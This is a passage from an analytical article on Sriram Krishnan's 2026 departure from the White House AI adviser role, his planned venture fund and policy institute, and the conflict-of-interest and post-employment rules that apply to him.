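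The sentence is also a Chinese retelling of an English report. English-language reporters often write that a departure "comes as" something else is happening, which means only that the two happened at about the same time. Reuters used this phrase about Krishnan's exit and Trump's interest in buying shares of AI companies. A translator could easily turn such a phrase into a claim about cause. The same article credits Krishnan with leading the drafting of the AI Action Plan, which is hard to reconcile with Ball's detailed account of drafting it himself. Unless The Information's English report gives a cause and a source for it, the safest reading is that Krishnan left after the policy had started to change.

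Krishnan's statements don't suggest that he left in protest. He had helped with the May testing agreements, and he told Quinn that giving defenders an early look at the most capable models was "a perfectly reasonable thing to do". The June order was voluntary, and Sacks had reportedly helped to weaken it. When Krishnan announced his departure, his side could still claim that it had prevented mandatory rules. Its clearest defeat was the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, which came six days later, too late to have caused his decision.

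The later reporting on who had power in the White House is hard to use for the same reason. On 18 June Axios described influence moving to a broader group of officials, but it attributed this partly to the departures of Sacks and Krishnan. Some of this shift had probably begun earlier. Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI, listened to him and helped reopen talks with Anthropic.

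Populists around Trump also put pressure on Krishnan's side. The Jerusalem Post's *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*, a longer version of the Reuters report, describes their warnings that widespread anger about data centers made AI a political risk. In his State of the Union speech in February, Trump said he had told the big technology companies to build their own power plants. This was a concession to the populists, but Krishnan could easily accept it because he already wanted companies to build more electricity supply.

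### Trump's interest in owning part of AI companies

On Friday, 5 June, the day before Krishnan's announcement, Trump talked to reporters on Air Force One about the government taking stakes in AI companies. He said "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that he planned to meet AI executives as soon as the following week. Brady named OpenAI as one of the companies the administration was reportedly considering.

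A government stake in OpenAI would let the public share in the profits if AI makes a few companies enormously rich. But the government would then own part of a company that it also tests, buys from and regulates, and OpenAI's competitors could reasonably wonder whether officials would treat them equally.

Krishnan may well have disliked the proposal. He told the Financial Times in July that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers, and buying shares in one AI company comes close to picking a winner. But only the timing connects the proposal to his exit. Reuters mentioned them together without reporting that one led to the other, and he had already told officials he was leaving by the time the Post broke the news on Saturday. He had also tolerated a milder arrangement when he defended chip sales to China that gave the government a share of the revenue.

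Trump signed the order on AI and cybersecurity on Tuesday that week, and on Friday he also told national security agencies to use more than one AI supplier, according to The Next Web. With so much happening, Krishnan's announcement was bound to come soon after something that might have bothered him.

### Influence without the job

Krishnan may have left because he expected to keep much of his influence. Bloomberg reported that he planned to remain an adviser, and Sacks said Krishnan would be an "outside adviser". According to devtake, White House spokesman Kush Desai told the Washington Post that the office looked forward to working with him "in his new venture".

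If Sacks did get Trump to postpone the cybersecurity order in May, he had already shown that this could work. Leaving also frees a former official from some conflict-of-interest rules.

Unlike Sacks, who co-chairs an official council, Krishnan has no government position as an outside adviser, and nothing guarantees that officials will consult him. A staff adviser sees drafts early and sits in the meetings where officials settle their disagreements, while an outsider usually has to wait for an invitation. White Houses also often promise to keep working with people who leave. The expectation of influence helps explain how Krishnan could leave during what he considered a critical period, but it is a weak reason for leaving.

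Krishnan had probably always meant to return to investing and, by June, with Sacks gone and the midterms approaching, had less reason to wait. The change in policy toward frontier models may have affected the timing. A reporter could check when he first told colleagues he planned to leave or approached investors. If he did either before he learned about Mythos, Mythos can't be the main reason he left. If he was still planning in early April to stay through 2027, the policy change becomes a much better explanation.

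### Who took over his work

On 8 June, when Ramesh wrote about Krishnan's departure, the White House had not named a successor or publicly explained who would take over his responsibilities. Ten days later, Axios described several people who were leading AI policy, none of whom had simply inherited his job.

Ryan Baasch at the NEC was the closest to a replacement. He already knew the effort to override state laws, so that part of the work could continue much as before.

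Responsibility for frontier models went to more senior people. Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, was leading talks on the sidelines of the G7 summit about access to advanced models, while Chris Fall of CAISI held technical meetings in Washington. Some officials had considered Lutnick a liability because he strayed from the administration's message on television, but a senior official told Axios, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but he was the person Amazon contacted about Anthropic's safeguards. Companies seem to have trusted him, and one source called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been openly hostile to Anthropic.

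Lutnick and Bessent had much more authority than Krishnan, but they had large departments to run. Axios thought Lind's planned departure would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. Krishnan had spent most of his career building software, so his exit probably reduced that expertise too.

devtake argued that the light-touch policy had lost its main defender inside the White House. That is plausible, but it overstates how much protection he provided. Krishnan was still in office on 12 June, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic anyway.

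### Praise from colleagues and investors

Sacks praised Krishnan's work on policy and "international diplomacy" and said it had helped to ensure "American AI dominance". Desai called him a "critical asset" and said he had left a very successful business career to serve, according to PYMNTS. Both men had worked with him or for the same president, and in the quoted remarks neither identified a decision that would have gone differently without him. Their praise suggests that he left on good terms, since the White House could have said much less if it had wanted to hurt him.

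Investors were more interested in what he would do next. One potential backer of his fund told The Information that Krishnan's experience in companies, investing and government would be very valuable to businesses dealing with complicated regulation, according to 金融界. The backer also said that several institutions had asked to know more about him. The comment shows that investors valued his time in government, though a potential backer is not a neutral judge.

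### The Indian-American press and immigration restrictionists

Indian and Indian-American outlets treated the departure as the end of a distinguished appointment. IANS's *Indian-American AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave White House* (2026) called him one of the highest-profile Indian-American technology advisers in the administration. Ramesh wrote in The American Bazaar that Krishnan's appointment had attracted attention in the technology industry and the Indian diaspora. The coverage was mostly about his career and visibility, with little on whether his policies had worked.

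Immigration restrictionists had led the attack on him in 2024, but The American Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to their cause, published only a short, neutral report on his exit. Brady mentioned the controversy over skilled immigration but did not welcome the departure or suggest that the dispute had caused it. There is little reason to think it did. The dispute was almost 18 months old, and Trump had since made H-1B visas much harder to get, so restrictionists had less to gain from forcing out an AI adviser.

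### Critics of the industry's influence

The harshest reaction came on 31 August, two months after he left, when the Revolving Door Project profiled him in a series on "AI villains" in the administration. The organization emphasized that a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, were major backers of Trump's 2024 campaign while Krishnan was a partner there. Each gave $2.5 million to a group that supported Trump and $12.5 million to Fairshake, which spends money on elections on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry.

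The profile also criticized him for his views. The delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 included nobody from the government's AI Safety Institute, and at the New Delhi summit a year later he said the European Union should be "less focused on doomerism". It is fair to object to both, but they show what Krishnan believed, not that he was doing his old firm a favor.

The donations are better evidence of a16z's influence, since they help explain why Trump's staff would listen to the firm. They don't show that Krishnan changed any policy for it. Sacks and Kratsios also wanted light regulation and more exports, so the administration might well have made the same choices without Krishnan. The critics would have a much stronger case if they could point to a decision that Krishnan pushed for despite his colleagues' opposition and that helped companies a16z had invested in.

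The Next Web asked whether Krishnan's new institution would give a16z another way to influence policy. That depends on who funds the institution and whether it ever disagrees with the firm.

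## What he has done since: the promised policy institution and the venture fund

Krishnan reportedly left the White House to start a policy institution, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of it. Nobody seems to have reported a name, launch, staff or donors. There has been news of a venture fund instead.

In his June post, Krishnan said the United States and its allies faced challenges with energy, data centers and wider access to AI. He planned on "building institutions that help tackle some of those challenges", according to NTD. Zakrzewski, citing a source, wrote in The Washington Post that the institution would influence technology policy.

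The Post's description sounds much more like a think tank or a campaign group than a venture fund. But "institutions" is a vague word, and Krishnan may have meant it to include the fund, since backing a company that makes power equipment for data centers is one way to work on energy. He may also have changed his mind, or he may be raising the fund first. A new institute can easily take a year to find donors and a director, so the fact that none has appeared after five months is only weak evidence that he has dropped the idea.

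### A $500 million fund

In early October, The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* reported that he wanted to invest in "growth- and later-stage companies", which already have products and customers and need money to expand. The summary on 金融界 gives more detail, including the number of sources for each claim.

Three people described the fund and its target of about $500 million. Only one said that Krishnan would be the sole general partner, which would let him choose investments without other partners' agreement. Two said the fund was still in preparation, with no date for a launch or for a first close, when the first investors commit their money. One expected it to start investing before the end of the year. Two said the potential backers included university endowments.

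Krishnan plans to invest in American AI companies, preferably ones working on national security or cybersecurity. He will look for companies that could work closely with the government, as aerospace companies do with NASA. NASA, for example, helped pay for SpaceX's development of the rocket and capsule that carry cargo to the International Space Station. One person expected him to hire people who had worked in both public policy and Silicon Valley.

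$500 million is large for a first fund, but it would buy only small stakes in successful AI companies. If Krishnan made 20 investments of $25 million, each would buy half a percent of a company worth $5 billion. Companies of that size can usually choose among much larger funds, so he has to offer them something besides money, most obviously his knowledge of Washington.

He could also let his backers put extra money directly into the same companies, which would allow him to make bigger offers. The practice has become popular as AI companies raise larger amounts, but 金融界 said it was unclear whether he would do it.

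There appear to be no later reports about the fund, so it is unclear whether he has raised any money or will make an investment this year. American venture funds usually file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of their first sale to investors. The notice gives the fund's name and the amount sold, so the first close will probably become public even if Krishnan doesn't announce it.

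### How a fund differs from a policy institute

Venture fund managers usually charge investors a yearly fee, often about 2 percent of the fund, and keep a share of the profits, often 20 percent. Krishnan's terms are not public, but on these typical terms a $500 million fund would bring in about $10 million a year in fees for salaries, offices and travel. If the investments eventually returned $1 billion, the managers would keep $100 million of the $500 million profit, and a sole general partner could keep most of that. If the fund lost money, he would get no share of profits but would still have collected the fees.

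People who run policy institutes normally get a salary, and it does not rise when a company's shares do.

| | Venture fund | Policy institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money | Investors who expect a profit | Mostly donors, who don't get it back |
| What counts as success | The companies become more valuable | Officials adopt its proposals |
| What the public can usually see | That the fund exists and how much it has raised | Yearly accounts and top salaries, if it is a tax-exempt nonprofit |
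| What usually stays private | Investors and many of the investments | Most donors' names |

One person can run both a policy institute and a venture fund, and some investment firms, including a16z, have their own policy staff. The risk is that readers can't tell whether a proposal is meant to benefit the country or the fund's investments. For example, if Krishnan's institute recommended that federal agencies buy more AI security software, and his fund owned part of a company that sells it, the recommendation might still be right. But readers would need to know about the investment to judge it.

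### The conflict-of-interest argument

Critics of the technology industry's role in government think venture capitalists take jobs in Washington, write rules that suit companies they own or hope to own, and then go back to investing. Krishnan's career fits this pattern well, since he was an investor before he joined the White House and plans to be one again.

The fund strengthens the criticism because government decisions would affect its companies more than most. For example, a security start-up chosen as one of the June order's "trusted partners" would have a large advantage over its competitors, and Krishnan could soon own part of such a company. He also spent 17 months arguing against complicated regulation, but a potential backer thinks his experience will help companies deal with it, and that experience becomes more valuable as the rules get more complicated.

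There is less evidence that he did anything for his old firm. The Revolving Door Project reports that a16z spent $100,000 in 2024 on lobbying Congress about technology, cryptocurrency and energy, and $30,000 in 2023 on lobbying about AI in health care. These amounts are far smaller than the founders' campaign donations, and they may cover only part of the firm's lobbying. In 2025, after Krishnan left the firm, a16z became one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a campaign group that favors light national rules on AI and started with more than $100 million. A firm that spends this much on politics can get officials' attention without a former partner in the White House. The Next Web cited earlier Bloomberg reporting on the firm's growing role in the administration's AI decisions, but did not identify a decision that Krishnan had changed.

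Knowing what Krishnan still owned would be more informative. Partners who leave a venture firm often keep a share of the profits from investments made while they were there, which can take ten years to be paid in full. If Krishnan kept such a share, he had a financial interest in a16z's companies while advising Trump on how to regulate their industry. The criticism is much weaker if he gave it up or sold it.

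His future plans are harder to deal with. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with, but an official who intends to start his own fund may not be negotiating with anyone. Such an official could help write cybersecurity policy knowing that he will soon invest in cybersecurity, and no disclosure form would show it. Krishnan had considered starting a fund before he joined the government, so it is reasonable to ask whether such plans influenced his advice, though nobody has shown that they did.

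Defenders answer that the government needs people who understand the technology and can't get them any other way. For the DeepSeek briefing, for example, the White House needed someone who could explain the new model that day. A career official might have been able to do this, but people with recent experience of building software and funding AI companies mostly work in the private sector, where they earn far more. Many would turn down a government job if they then had to stay out of their industry for years. Short service also keeps officials' knowledge fairly current, which matters in a field where a model can be out of date within months.

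The defenders are right about recruitment, and that is a reason to let people move between government and industry. It doesn't justify keeping their finances private, because publishing a list of one's investments, though unpleasant, is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career.

### What is known about his finances

Political appointees above a certain level of pay must file a public form listing their assets, debts and outside jobs. ProPublica's *Trump Team Financials*, a searchable collection of 3,196 documents on 1,573 of Trump's appointees, is the obvious place to look first for Krishnan's. News coverage of him does not seem to discuss a disclosure form or an ethics waiver, which lets an official work on matters in which he has a financial interest, but either may exist. If he had to file a public form, he also had to file a final one within 30 days of leaving, and anyone can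 request a copy.

The most concrete financial interest on the public record belongs to his wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy. In May 2025, four months after Krishnan started at the White House, she announced a $20 million venture fund called Schema Ventures. She runs it alone, as he reportedly plans to run his. *Aarthi Ramamurthy unveils Schema Ventures’ $20 million first fund* (Garfinkle, 2025) lists Marc Andreessen of a16z and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up program Y Combinator, among its investors.

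Under the main federal conflict-of-interest law, a spouse's financial interests count as the official's own. Krishnan therefore could not legally work on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect one of Schema's companies unless he had a waiver or qualified for an exemption. Particular matters include a contract for one company or a regulation aimed at a single industry, but usually not a broad policy such as the AI Action Plan, which affects much of the economy.

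The companies Garfinkle names are small and very unlike the frontier labs. Cosmic Robotics makes robots that install solar panels, Confido Health helps clinics with office work, and Powerhouse makes software for law firms. It is hard to see how Krishnan's work would have given any of them special help. Andreessen's investment looks worse. He expects a return, but a new fund manager benefits a great deal from a famous early backer, and Andreessen had a large financial interest in policies that Krishnan, the manager's husband, was working on. Ramamurthy had her own long career in technology and knew Andreessen before Krishnan entered government, so the investment could easily have happened anyway. The White House could have answered the question by explaining how it had handled the conflict, if it thought there was one.

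Much more is known about David Sacks. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency investments after Trump named him czar, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He still needed permission to work on matters related to the investments he kept. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* describes a White House memo of 5 March 2025 that let him work on general policy for the cryptocurrency industry. A second waiver, in June, covered his AI investments.

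In *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specializes in government ethics, said of the cryptocurrency waiver, "This is graft." Graft normally means using public office for private gain, and the waiver does not prove that Sacks did this. He had also sold a great deal. But according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), outsiders could not check the facts in the waiver because his disclosure form was not public.

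Sacks kept his role at Craft while he served, whereas Krishnan had left a16z, so Krishnan's position was cleaner in that respect. But the White House documented Sacks's conflicts. No waiver for Krishnan is known, and without a disclosure form for him, that could mean either that he had no conflict or that reporters paid more attention to Sacks, who was better known.

### What the law lets him do now

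The main limits on former officials are in a criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, which mostly restricts whom they can contact on behalf of someone else. It does not stop them from working in an industry they used to oversee, or Krishnan from starting a fund.

A permanent ban applies to every former executive branch official. It bars Krishnan from contacting the government on someone else's behalf about a specific contract, license, lawsuit or similar matter if he worked on it personally and substantially in office. The ban doesn't cover general policy, so he can represent a company in a discussion of the AI Action Plan. But if he played a substantial part in the May 2026 testing agreement with xAI, he probably can't ever contact the government for xAI about that agreement. A related two-year ban covers specific matters under his official responsibility in his last year,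 even if he didn't work on them himself.

"Senior" officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they can't ask their former agency for official action on any subject on someone else's behalf. For this purpose, the law treats the whole Executive Office of the President, including OSTP, the NEC and the Office of the National Cyber Director, as one agency. The ban also covers contacts with the president. If Krishnan was senior, it applies to him until 30 June 2027.

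The public record does not make clear whether he was. The title "senior policy adviser" does not settle the matter. The legal test depends mainly on how the president appointed him and whether his basic salary was above a threshold of a little under $200,000 a year. The highest White House staff, who usually have the title "assistant to the president", face a stricter two-year ban, but press accounts never give Krishnan that title.

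Krishnan might once also have been bound by Biden's ethics pledge for appointees, which extended the cooling-off period for senior officials to two years. ProPublica reported that Trump rescinded the order requiring the pledge on his first day back in office, which was also the day Krishnan started work.

| What Krishnan might do | If he was not senior | If he was senior |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy paper | Allowed | Allowed |
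| Give Trump his own advice when asked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Call the NEC for a company he has funded | Allowed, unless it concerns a specific matter covered by the general bans | Banned until 30 June 2027 |
| Call the Commerce Department for the same company | Allowed, with the same exception | Allowed, with the same exception |

He could legally start his institute and publish a paper on how to choose trusted partners, whatever his White House rank, even if the proposal would help his fund. But if he ranked as senior, sending the paper to the NEC on the institute's behalf and asking officials to adopt it could break the cooling-off rule. The law makes an exception for people who work for universities, but not for those who work for ordinary think tanks.

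Krishnan can also legally advise the president informally from outside government if he speaks for himself. Trump could ask him whether the government should test more models, and he could answer without disclosing what he owns. If Trump asked which security companies to trust, it would probably be legal for Krishnan to name one from his portfolio unless he was acting for the company, but most people would call that a conflict of interest.

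The informality suits him but is worse for the public. If Trump made him a special government employee, as Sacks was, he would have to disclose his finances to ethics officials and stay out of particular matters that affected his fund unless he got a waiver. An unpaid friend of the administration whom officials occasionally call has no such duties. Krishnan mentioned frequent talks with former colleagues on *Law, disrupted*, and outsiders can't tell whether those talks are harmless, though they may be.

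The third case is the hardest. Suppose Krishnan's fund buys part of a security start-up, and the company asks him to call Ryan Baasch, his former colleague at the NEC, to get Baasch's help in making it a trusted partner. If Krishnan was senior, the call would be a crime before July 2027. If he wasn't, it would be legal as long as the company's application was a new matter and he had not worked on it in government.

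Even a senior official has ways around the cooling-off rule. Krishnan could tell the company's chief executive whom to call and what to say, because the law generally allows help behind the scenes. He could also call the Commerce Department himself, since he never worked there. That department tests frontier models and issues chip export licenses, so it may matter more to an AI company than the White House does.

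Congress could close some of these gaps by extending the cooling-off period to every agency that a White House adviser regularly dealt with. For Krishnan, that would certainly include the Commerce Department. Such a rule would make it harder to recruit investors for these jobs, but probably not by much, because they could still return to investing the day they left and would only have to let someone else contact those agencies for a year.
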